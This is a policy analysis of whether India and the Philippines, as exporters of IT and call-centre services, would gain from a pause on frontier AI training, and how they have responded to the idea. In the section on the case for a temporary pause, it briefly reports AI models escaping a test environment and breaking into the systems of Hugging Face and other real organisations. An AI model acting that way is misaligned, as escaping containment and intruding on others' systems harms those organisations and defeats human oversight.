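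Share prices are even less useful for the Philippines. Many of its call centres belong to foreign companies such as Concentrix, listed in New York, and Teleperformance, listed in Paris, which both have offices in many other countries. Shares in Accenture, which also has large operations in the Philippines, fell 17.5% in one day in June after it forecast weak sales, partly because of the Iran war's effect on its Middle Eastern business, according to Singh, in *IT consulting firms fall after Iran war hits Accenture forecast*. Jobs and pay at call centres in Manila could have stayed the same despite that fall.

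## What exporting countries have said about limits on AI

Nine days after Amodei called for slower progress, officials at India's IT ministry told reporters that India had no reason to pause its AI work. They were answering a question about India's own efforts and gave no opinion on whether American companies should stop training better models.

People who support "limits on AI" can want different things. Safety rules make companies test their models or report accidents. Worker protection gives people notice, retraining or money when an employer automates their jobs. AI companies could obey both and still train better models. The Indian government has moved towards safety rules since September, and its plans for workers are mostly about skills, but it hasn't backed a halt to training AI models.

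| India's position | Training frontier models | Access to AI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance guidelines, November 2025 | Prefer innovation to restraint | More data and computing power | Training programmes |
| Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary measures | Affordable connections, shared benefits | Skills |
| Talks with the US, June 2026 | No limit requested | No sudden loss of American models | Not in the IT secretary's account |
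| BRICS declaration, September 2026 | No restraint | Wider access for poorer countries | Digital skills |
| IT ministry, September and October 2026 | No reason for India to pause | Models and applications for Indians | Skills, in a promised consultation |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

India once paid more attention to the dangers of frontier AI. In November 2023 it signed a declaration on those dangers at Bletchley Park in Britain, along with 27 other countries, including the Philippines and Kenya. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, ministers from more than twenty countries, again including India and the Philippines, agreed to work out the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Such a threshold could in principle lead to a halt, since a company whose model crossed it would need better safeguards before continuing.

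Later summits moved away from this subject. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of "AI safety" in the summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in Delhi, where India hosted the summit in February 2026. Their count appears in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the research centre Carnegie India.

The count exaggerates the change, because the Delhi declaration covers "secure and trusted AI" instead, and one of the summit's working groups proposed a shared library of safety tests for developing countries. But the subject did change. Governments at Bletchley discussed what frontier models might do to humanity, while those in Delhi discussed how to get AI into clinics and schools.

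Dropping the word probably also made it easier for countries to sign. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, but both endorsed the Delhi one, along with China and Russia. A text that so many rivals could accept was unlikely to restrict their AI companies. It had 88 endorsements when the summit ended, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and later had more than ninety.

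The governments agreed that poorer countries need reliable digital infrastructure and affordable connections, in a passage quoted in TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit declaration*. Twenty-five countries and organisations also endorsed a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources such as computing power.

The summit's most useful result for service exporters may be a promise by thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to publish anonymous summaries of how people use their models. The summaries are meant to help governments understand the effect on jobs. If they showed that American companies were using AI for many more customer calls each month, officials in Manila would have some warning before contracts came up for renewal. But the promise is voluntary, and global summaries might not show what was happening to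 calls that Filipinos used to answer.

India's IT ministry included "Innovation over Restraint" among the seven principles in the AI governance guidelines it published in November 2025. Two months earlier, NITI Aayog had called AI a potential "decisive lever" for reaching 8% growth. Neither statement was a response to a proposed frontier pause, since the AI companies' leaders hadn't yet called for one, but both show that Indian officials saw slow adoption as the bigger danger.

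### Access to American models

In June 2026 the Indian government objected to a limit on who could use some AI models. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' use of two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington. He said India could not build public services on American models if it faced "abrupt cutoffs", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

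Krishnan received an assurance that "trusted partners" would keep their access, a pledge also reported by Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*. (Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies for AI.) But five days later, Indian government sources said the United States still wanted some restrictions in place before allowing wide distribution, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). An American official, Jacob Helberg, described a gradual release to trusted partners.

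Krishnan talked about health care, farming and government services, but losing access to new models could also be disastrous for software exports. Suppose the Ohio insurer could use a new coding model and its supplier in Bengaluru could not. The supplier's ninety engineers cost the insurer $4.5 million a year. If the model cut the hours needed by 60%, thirty-six engineers in Ohio could do the same work for $4.3 million, and the insurer would have a good reason to move it there. If the supplier had the model too, thirty-six engineers in Bengaluru would cost only $1.8 million.

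A frontier pause wouldn't put Bengaluru at this disadvantage, because nobody in Ohio would have the better model either. India could therefore demand equal access to existing models and still support a halt in training new ones. The June talks are evidence that India wants American models, but they don't show what it thinks of a pause.

The talks suggest that India would least like a slowdown in which American regulators held back each new model from foreigners while American companies used it. Indian suppliers would then fall behind their rivals and still face as much automation.

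### The September declaration and the ministry's answer

The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes India, China, Brazil and Russia, met in Delhi over a weekend and adopted a joint declaration on the day Amodei published his essay. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development. They also called for safe AI, wider access for poorer countries and a workforce with digital skills.

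The BRICS declaration includes no limits on frontier development, but this is not evidence that its members rejected Amodei's proposal, because diplomats usually settle most of such a text well before a summit. The BRICS foreign ministers had agreed on much the same points in May. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* describes their aims as more accessible AI resources and systems that are safe, reliable and inclusive.

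The IT ministry's comments on 21 September are better evidence, because reporters asked directly about the call to slow down. Unnamed ministry sources said "We are not at the frontier end of it", so India had no reason to pause its research. They said the problem came from frontier models, while India mainly wanted applications and models that work for its own people (*No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, Business Standard, 2026).

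By July, the government's IndiaAI Mission had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million hours of AI chip time, according to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips, which together would use up that allocation in less than four days. A pause that applied only to the largest training runs would barely affect India's projects.

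This also means that India could support a frontier pause without slowing its own research much. The ministry's sources didn't express support for one. They may have been avoiding opposition to the Trump administration, which rejects a halt, or just answering the question as they understood it.

A week later, Business Standard went further than the ministry in its own analysis, arguing that slowing down could delay what India is still building, such as the twenty Indian models the government has chosen to support. This is a good argument against a pause on all AI development, but a much weaker one against a pause that stops only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, since India's developers could keep working.

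### A turn towards safety rules

India's government took the safety warnings seriously even while it rejected a pause for the country. Ministry sources said they were already tightening the rules on what companies must report after an AI incident, and how quickly. A few days earlier the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said AI safety is harder to imagine than nuclear safety because AI isn't a physical technology.

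On 8 October Vaishnaw went further and said the time had come to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *'Time has come'* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month. It would focus mainly on safety in the use of AI, particularly deepfakes, but also cover skills and making sure nobody is left behind. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he wanted technical safeguards as well as legislation, and expected the industry to take most of the responsibility for managing the risks.

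By 23 October Vaishnaw was saying AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Months earlier, the government had said India didn't yet need a law covering AI in every industry. This is a real change in policy, but it concerns how people use AI. A law against deepfakes would protect voters and fraud victims in India without affecting how many calls an American phone company automates.

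In early December the consultation paper was about a month late. The ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The consultation paper might therefore address frontier models more directly than Vaishnaw first suggested.

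The same ministry still wants faster development at home. Two days before the report of the delay, Krishnan urged India to move early into robotics and to make its own products instead of supporting other countries' inventions, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026).

### The case for a temporary pause

Some Indian commentators want the government to do more. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in the newspaper The Pioneer, MK (2026) urged India to open talks with the United States, China and other leading AI countries on a limited agreement. The agreement would let independent evaluators work inside AI companies and see their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability levels that trigger extra testing or a temporary halt. The agreement would have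 a fixed review date.

MK's reasons are mostly about security. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. MK is sceptical of predictions of human extinction but thinks governments shouldn't wait for something worse when accidents are already happening.

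He also argues that countries without frontier companies deserve a say before they "absorb the disruption". That disruption could include lost call-centre and software work, but he doesn't mention service exports, and his argument applies equally to countries without them. He doesn't estimate what a pause would be worth to India.

MK's main worry about his proposal is that a pause would "freeze the existing hierarchy", leaving American and Chinese companies permanently ahead. He therefore wants India to demand wider access, public computing power and models in local languages as part of the deal. India has objected to a similar arrangement in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never signed. The treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and requires the other members to give up such weapons.

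Whether a pause would freeze the ranking depends on how governments write it. Suppose the best American model scores 100 and the best Indian one scores 40. If the rule caps all models at 100, the Indian developer can keep improving and the gap shrinks. If the rule bars developers from training a model better than their last one, the Indian developer stays at 40. MK's capability thresholds are closer to the first rule, so his pause would probably help Indian developers catch up, provided they could get enough chips.

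But for Indian software exporters, access to AI models matters more than how the models rank. Many already use American models to provide their services. If a pause let India's own models catch up, these exporters would have a replacement in case the US government restricted access again. American clients would also have another cheap model for automating work they now outsource, so the exporters might not welcome the change.

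Another opinion article, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), urged the government to use the moment to shape AI safety through legislation that other emerging economies could copy. The India Forum (2026) had warned in April that companies were building superintelligent models without enough regard for safety, and that India shouldn't "sleepwalk into AI adoption". A training halt alone wouldn't address the second warning, which is about using AI, because an Indian bank could adopt a badly tested model just as easily during a pause.

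### Commentators who want faster adoption

A more common view is that India should focus on how it uses AI. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India because it isn't pushing the frontier. Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, advised India in Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026) to spread existing applications through the economy and invest in frontier AI only selectively.

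Founding Fuel's *India Is Asking the Wrong Question About AI* argues that India suffers from too little automation and would gain most from small improvements spread across millions of workers and businesses. This is plausible for the country as a whole, since a small factory that still keeps its accounts on paper could gain a lot from existing software. The argument is less comforting for a software tester in Bengaluru whose employer started automating years ago.

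None of these is really an argument against a frontier pause. If India's gains come mostly from spreading existing AI, it would lose little by waiting a year for better models. Belinga's advice therefore makes a pause seem less harmful to India but no more beneficial, because clients in Ohio can also spread existing AI through their businesses.

In *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models* (2026), Suresh Prabhu, a former Indian trade minister, and Shobhit Mathur want India to buy chips and train its own models, but see little value in becoming second best at what OpenAI already does. They suggest studying how the human brain learns so much from so few examples on about 20 watts of power. If such research succeeded, it could produce more capable AI without huge data centres, which would make a pause that relied on limiting chips much harder to enforce.

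### Business leaders and opposition politicians

India's IT industry hasn't treated new models as essential to its near-term growth. In September, the head of Nasscom, Srikanth Velamakanni, said that Indian companies would have five to ten years of work putting AI to use even if innovation stopped immediately, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). He wasn't asking for innovation to stop.

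If Velamakanni is right, suppliers would lose less installation work in a one-year pause than the $18 billion estimated earlier, because engineers could work on unfinished projects. However, he runs Fractal, which sells AI services, so he has an interest in telling clients that there is plenty to buy now.

Pankit Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubts that a slowdown will happen. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026), he says that AI companies face too much pressure from competitors, and that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. An exporter who agrees with him has little reason to lobby for a pause, because the expected gain depends on the chance of success as well as the size of the benefit. For example, if a pause would bring India $7 billion of income but had a 2% chance of happening, the expected gain would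 be $140 million.

Sunil Mittal, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Bharti Enterprises, has argued that India could gain from a slowdown in American AI investment because it would leave room for more data-centre projects in India. India has about 1,575 megawatts of data-centre capacity, which the ratings agency Crisil expects to grow fivefold by March 2030, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026). Mittal's argument concerns data centres rather than software exports, and it assumes that demand for computing holds up, which a long pause might prevent.

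In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the Delhi AI summit disorganised, and India's governing BJP and the opposition Congress party argued over whether the event had damaged the country's reputation (Sunil 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India's AI Summit 'disorganized'*). The dispute is one of the parties' best-known arguments about AI, but it had nothing to do with limits.

### Using slow adoption as time to prepare

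India's Economic Survey for 2024–25, which the finance ministry published in January 2025, contains the official argument closest to a case for delay. In its chapter on labour and AI, the Survey argues that unreliable models, high costs and poor infrastructure were slowing companies' adoption of AI, and that the government could use that time to train workers and build institutions to support them.

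A frontier pause would only partly extend the time, because existing AI would keep getting cheaper and spreading. A rule that slowed the use of AI would fit the Survey's reasoning better than a halt in training. The Survey describes a delay that India was already getting and does not propose that another country create one.

V. Anantha Nageswaran, India's chief economic adviser, has since called AI "a stress test of our state capacity" and warned of growing inequality. Outlook Business' *How AI's Productivity Boom Could Trigger a Consumption Crisis in India* sets his warning beside figures from CareEdge, a ratings agency. The Indian IT industry's staff costs grew 19% in the year to March 2023 but only 5% in the year to March 2025, because pay rises were weak and headcounts were flat. AI can't explain all of this slowdown, since coding tools were still fairly weak for much of that time and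 companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. But the slowdown means the job market for engineers was already poor before today's models arrived.

The value of extra time depends on what a government does with it. Almost two years after the Survey, the paper on regulation and skills that Vaishnaw promised has still not appeared. If India spent a one-year pause the same way, the software tester in Bengaluru would earn another year's salary but might be no better prepared to find a new job.

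### The Philippines and the limits of its own laws

The Philippines has supported international principles on AI safety since the Bletchley summit, but these were not written to address call centre work. In February 2024, ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian countries it belongs to, published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics. The guide advises companies on managing risks and recommends that governments improve workers' skills. A month later, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe AI without a vote. The resolution, also non-binding, promotes trustworthy systems and wider access for developing countries.

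Philippine lawmakers have approached the problem through labour law. A 2023 House of Representatives bill, the Protection of Labor Against Artificial Intelligence Automation Act, aimed to protect workers from being replaced by AI, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in 2025. The industry association IBPAP prefers training, while the union BIEN has focused on job cuts and floating status.

These positions could matter a great deal to a worker in Manila, though they don't concern the training of new models. If the Philippine Congress shortened the six months for which an employer can leave people on floating status, a dismissed agent could collect severance pay and look for other work sooner, whether or not OpenAI released a better voice model next year.

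A more serious weakness of a law that stopped Philippine employers from replacing people with AI is that it wouldn't apply to their customers abroad. If a call centre in Manila couldn't use an AI agent, the American phone company that hired it could buy one itself and cancel part of the contract. Manila would lose the calls and also the income from running the AI. Only an American rule could stop the phone company from automating the calls.

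## Whether an export interest could change a government's position

Neither India nor the Philippines is known to have asked for a pause to protect its service exports. If export losses grew, one of them might, since governments often support or oppose treaties for economic reasons.

In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a way to predict which countries would want strict environmental treaties. Their later summary, *National Self-interest* (2002), bases the prediction on how much a country suffers from pollution and how much it would have to spend to reduce it. Countries that suffer a lot and can cut pollution cheaply should be "pushers", while countries that suffer little and would pay a lot should be "draggers". "Intermediates" suffer a lot but would also pay a lot, and "bystanders" suffer little and would pay little.

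A country deciding whether to support a pause has to weigh the income it would lose to models better than today's against what it would give up at home by waiting for them.

| | Better models would take little income | Better models would take a lot of income |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting costs little** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **Waiting costs a lot** | Dragger | Intermediate |

The next table shows where India and the Philippines fall, using the earlier examples of a one-year pause. It assumes that existing models can deliver 90% of AI's domestic gains.

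| Estimate of AI's gains at home | Income the pause saves | Income the pause costs | Position | Position if existing models can cause 90% of export losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Cognizant | $7–13 billion | $6 billion | Pusher | Bystander |
| India, NITI Aayog | $7–13 billion | $55 billion | Intermediate | Dragger |
| Philippines, Public First | $1.3–2.7 billion | $3 billion | Intermediate | Dragger |

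If today's models can already cause 90% of the losses, a one-year pause would save India only $2 billion and the Philippines $0.4 billion. Neither government would then have much reason to ask for a pause, however badly its exporters were doing.

These labels are rough, and the theory behind them has a mixed record. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that it predicted most countries' positions on protecting the ozone layer, but only the pushers' positions well on acid rain. When Rowlands applied it to climate change, 11 of 24 countries behaved as expected. Random guessing among three types of behaviour would have got about eight right.

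A pause also differs from an environmental treaty because India would have little to stop. The restrictions would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, and India's exporters would benefit whether or not India signed. A government in that position may hope for a pause without making any diplomatic effort to bring one about.

Learning of losses at home can also change a government's position. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. If India's software exports fell by a tenth in a year, its government might react similarly. It could then ask for a pause even if existing models had caused most of the fall, in which case a pause would do little to reverse it.

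### What workers and companies have asked for

Governments usually hear about export losses from the companies and workers who suffer them. Those groups have asked for other things, and if they wanted a pause, some would probably have said so by now.

In November 2026 a Philippine workers' group, BPO Employees Solidarity, threatened a national work stoppage over AI. Ayeng (2026), in *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved*, reports that the group was worried about TaskUs, an American outsourcing company where account closures and restructuring had reportedly affected more than 1,000 permanent employees. The group demands consultation, fair redeployment, income protection, retraining and help in finding jobs, but does not demand a halt to AI development.

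Many call-centre workers also like the AI tools they have. They use them to reply faster, correct their grammar and cope with heavy workloads, but fear that AI will eventually replace them (Guanzon, 2026, *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*). A frontier pause would suit these workers quite well, because it would delay models that could replace them without taking away the tools they use now.

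Philippine politicians have also concentrated on dismissals. A Senate bill from Erwin Tulfo would make employers retrain workers before laying them off because of AI, and pay more to those they dismiss, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (2026). Employers would also have to show that they had no alternative to the layoffs. Like the House bill that lapsed in 2025, Tulfo's bill wouldn't stop American clients from automating their own calls.

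Nasscom has asked for a three-year government scheme to help India's IT companies develop and sell AI services and retrain staff, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*. So the threatened sectors do lobby, as the theory would suggest, but for money rather than restraint.

Service exporters might not campaign for a pause even if they would gain from one. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest because each member benefits from the others' efforts without having to contribute. Suppose a pause is worth $7 billion to India, and a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of one by one percentage point. The campaign would have an expected value of $70 million to India, but a company that receives 5%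 of the benefit would expect to gain only $3.5 million, so it won't pay for the campaign alone. Suppliers in Poland and Colombia would also benefit without paying anything.

Olson also argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily, and that large groups can organise if they give members something extra for joining. Nasscom already organises India's IT companies and could ask for a pause on their behalf, so difficulty organising cannot explain their silence. Olson's explanation fits the workers better. BPO Employees Solidarity expected a little over 100 people at its first general assembly, in an industry of 1.9 million.

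### How Indian bank clerks slowed computers

Indian office workers have slowed the adoption of a technology before. In 1966 a union of insurance workers called a one-day strike against computers at the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation, according to a finance minister's statement to the Parliament of India (1966). The union's campaign kept the corporation from installing a computer in Calcutta, according to *Thinking Together* (2003), an article defending the campaign that appeared in People's Democracy, a Communist party weekly.

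Bank workers had a larger effect. On 8 September 1983, 58 banks signed an agreement on computers with three unions, as a minister confirmed in the Parliament of India's *Written Answers* (1984). The terms appear in the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989). Banks could not dismiss anyone because of the machines and had to find displaced workers new work in the same town. Most rural branches could use machines only for management records and general ledgers.

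A revised agreement in 1987 set stricter limits on each machine, which could have no more than 256 kilobytes of memory and do only one job, such as savings accounts or payroll. Operators received an extra 350 rupees a month. The banks could install no more than 5,700 machines by September 1989, although a central bank committee had recommended 30,000.

By the end of that month the banks had installed 4,776 machines, 16% of the committee's target, and only 3,409 were handling live work. The unions were partly responsible, but branches also had too little space and unreliable electricity, and few companies sold suitable equipment. The banks as a whole didn't reach the unions' limit, so these problems would probably have kept them well below the target of 30,000 even without it.

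The unions kept their influence after the agreement. In 1990 the finance minister, Madhu Dandavate, promised to introduce computers only with the unions' consent (Parliament of India, *Oral Answers*, 1990). The plan then was to computerise about 500 of the 39,000 public-sector branches within two or three years. By March 1993 banks had begun fully computerising only 28 branches, according to *Growth of Computerisation in the Banking Industry*, a speech by the central bank's governor (Rangarajan, 1993).

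Slowing the adoption of computers harmed other people. A 1996 commentary in Business Standard argued that the central bank contributed to the 1992 securities scandal by giving in to its unions and failing to computerise its public debt office. It also pointed out that State Bank of India had equally strong unions but had started using computers in the 1960s, so managers must share some of the blame.

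The bank clerks' success depended on conditions that call centres don't have. Most of the banks' customers were in India, and the government owned nearly all the large banks, which faced the same limits. Customers of a Madras branch that kept its paper ledgers therefore had few computerised banks to switch to. But if call centres in Manila agreed to similar limits, an American phone company could move its calls to Colombia or buy an AI agent.

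The clerks' agreement also limited the use of computers in their own workplaces, not the development of better ones. They could enforce it by refusing to operate the machines, but Filipino call-centre agents have no comparable power over OpenAI.

### Why service exporters may stay silent

The companies with the best access to governments sell AI. Nasscom estimates that India's technology services companies earn $10–12 billion from AI services, according to Prokerala's *AI to expand, not reduce role of India's IT services sector* (2026). That is only 3–4% of the industry's revenue, but it is the part investors want to see grow. In the 1980s, Tata Consultancy Services similarly earned money by training staff to audit bank computers while bank clerks were trying to limit how many computers there were.

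Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries whose companies sold pollution-control equipment favoured stricter pollution rules. India's suppliers sell the technology that a pause would restrict, so they have reason to oppose one. But Nasscom expects growing demand for AI governance and cybersecurity. A law that required American companies to test and audit their AI could bring these suppliers new contracts, so they might support strict safety rules while opposing a pause.

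Multinationals have even less reason to ask for a pause. If an American bank replaces half its staff in Bengaluru with AI, it keeps the savings. The manager of the Bengaluru office might privately want a pause, but can hardly lobby the Indian government against the bank's plans.

A public request for a pause could also frighten clients. Suppose the Ohio insurer is about to sign a five-year contract when its supplier tells a newspaper that better AI would ruin the supplier's business. The insurer might reasonably choose a rival that says it is ready for better AI. Nasscom could make the request on behalf of all the companies so that none is singled out, but clients might then worry about India as a whole.

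Governments have the same problem. At the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings in April 2026, Philippine finance secretary Frederick Go named outsourcing as a source of future jobs and said it was moving into AI and data analytics, according to the Philippine Department of Finance's *Sec. Frederick Go* (2026). He could not easily tell investors that and then ask Washington to stop AI from destroying the industry.

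An exporting government that wanted a pause would probably ask for it on safety grounds, because that wouldn't alarm clients. Officials' public silence about exports is therefore weak evidence of what they think. India's recent interest in AI safety could be partly economic, although its plans so far have little to do with software exports.

### Retraining, AI services and trade talks

A government worried about jobs has options that don't depend on Washington or Beijing, and retraining is the most popular. The Philippines plans to spend $25 million a year on it, according to *Philippines Commits $25M Annually to Shield BPO Workforce From AI Disruption*, an article by the outsourcing company Unity Connect. Divided among 1.9 million workers, that is $13 each, or about three hours' pay for an agent earning $4 an hour. If it went to 50,000 people, each could take a $500 course.

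A one-year pause might save the Philippines income worth 50 to 100 times that budget. But the government can start a course within months, while it can't secure a pause however much it spends.

It is less clear whether the courses work. Nasscom says that more than two million Indian technology workers have AI skills and that 100,000–200,000 have advanced training. These figures measure how many people were trained, but a software tester can finish a course and still lose their job. India's banks are a more encouraging example. According to the Reserve Bank of India, by September 1989 they had trained 12,761 employees as data-entry operators and 2,372 officers as programmers or analysts. But the banks had promised not to dismiss anyone and knew which machines the trainees would use. A call centre that is losing clients can't make that promise or know which tools its trainees will need.

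Retrained workers may also leave the country. According to Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026), economists and education experts want the Philippines to rethink its workforce strategy because AI threatens the jobs it has traditionally invested in, while skilled workers look for better jobs abroad. A call-centre agent who retrains as a nurse and moves to Germany may still send money home, but the Philippines would lose their taxes and much of their spending.

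India could also help its suppliers sell more AI services, as Nasscom has requested. If the scheme raised their AI revenue by a fifth, they would earn about $2 billion more a year, though some of that would replace older work, as it has at TCS. The request is for the 2027–28 budget, so funding could start in April 2027 at the earliest. Small suppliers would probably benefit most, because they struggle to release engineers for training while serving clients.

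Trade talks could be more valuable than lobbying for a pause, particularly for the Philippines. A proposed American cap on foreign call centres could cost the Philippine industry up to $3.5 billion a year. A one-year pause would save the industry $3.3–6.7 billion of exports in total, if its eventual loss to AI is $10 billion a year. Blocking the cap for two years could therefore be worth as much as the pause. Philippine diplomats have limited influence in Washington and would do better to use it on call-centre rules than on a pause.

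Regional agreements are less useful for this purpose. Southeast Asian countries have drawn up a digital trade pact, which BPO Employees Solidarity criticises for lacking enforceable protection against losing jobs to AI. Even with such protection, the pact wouldn't bind the American companies that provide most of the industry's work.

### What India and the Philippines could bring to an agreement

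A halt in training depends mainly on the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the size of this gap may affect what the two countries would sign. No decision by India or the Philippines would change the gap much.

India might still help the United States and China agree. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that countries with ties to both powers can gain influence by delaying, cooperating selectively and helping to write shared rules. India did some of this in February, when it persuaded both governments to endorse the Delhi declaration. But the declaration was voluntary, and getting them to accept a binding limit would be much harder. The Philippines has less room to do this because it is a military ally of the United States.

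Indian and Philippine votes at the United Nations would help mostly by making a pause more legitimate, since they could not make an American company stop training AI models. If India and other developing countries backed a pause, critics would find it harder to call it a plan by rich countries to keep AI for themselves.

India's data centres might matter more, because a pause would fail if companies could move their training there. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 of them would use about 200 megawatts, an eighth of India's current data-centre capacity. India's centres are scattered and most lack suitable chips, so no company could move such a run there within a month. But India's capacity is expected to grow fivefold by 2030, so its promise not to host forbidden training would become more valuable each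 year.

India could threaten to shut AI companies out of its market, but carrying out the threat would hurt Indian suppliers, which need American models to compete. It also can't recall the Indian engineers who work at American AI companies. It could offer engineers to inspect data centres and test models, which would give some experienced software testers new work. But an inspection agency would probably need only thousands of people, so this would hardly affect employment in Bengaluru.

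A treaty could also put pressure on India. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals under which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The United States buys more than half of India's software exports, and more of those exports include AI each year. If the United States joined such a treaty, India might have to sign to keep its customers there, even if the pause did little for its exports.

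### Three designs for a pause

The terms of a pause would affect exporters as much as its length. The table covers India and the Philippines together for one year, using the earlier example in which automation would eventually cost them $60 billion of exports a year. It lists American and worldwide limits on use separately because they would have very different effects in the two countries.

| Design | Exports saved | Effect at home | Likely appeal |
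|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt alone | $20–40 billion | Better models arrive late | Modest |
| Halt with guaranteed access to existing models | $20–40 billion, with less risk of sudden cutoffs | Better models arrive late, but existing ones stay available | Strongest, especially for India |
| Halt with limits on AI use by American clients | $43–51 billion | Same as a training halt alone | Strong, but hard to get |
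| Halt with limits on AI use everywhere | Up to $60 billion | Countries also lose the use of existing AI | Weak for governments, perhaps stronger for unions |

A training halt alone would leave Indian suppliers exposed to the kind of sudden cutoff that India complained about in June. Guaranteed access would remove that risk at little cost to AI companies, since they would be selling models they had already built. But the US government might refuse to include models that are good at breaking into computer networks.

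Limiting American clients' use of AI would save more exports, and Indian hospitals and factories could go on using it as before. In theory this is the best design for exporters, but American companies would have to pay to keep jobs in Bengaluru and Manila while India and the Philippines accepted no limits themselves.

If the limits applied everywhere, the exporters would probably lose. India would protect about $20 billion of income, but delaying all of AI's gains at home by a year would cost it $56 billion on Cognizant's estimate and ten times as much on NITI Aayog's. The Philippines would protect $4 billion and give up $31 billion. A union of call-centre workers might still prefer this design, because its members would keep their wages while other people bore most of the losses.

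Rich countries could also pay exporters to join. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggest such payments for poorer countries that find environmental rules too expensive. If a one-year pause saved India $7 billion but cost it $11 billion, because existing models could deliver only 80% of the gains that Cognizant expects, a payment of $4 billion would make up the difference. On NITI Aayog's estimate of the gains, the payment would have to be $48 billion even if existing models could deliver 90% of them, and the US Congress would be unlikely to approve that much.

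India might accept computing power and a part in writing the rules instead of some of the cash. Experts in India have urged the government to create its own safety framework rather than copy an American pact, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). India could plausibly sign a pause on those terms if it were also guaranteed access to existing models, even though it would never have proposed a pause to protect its exports.
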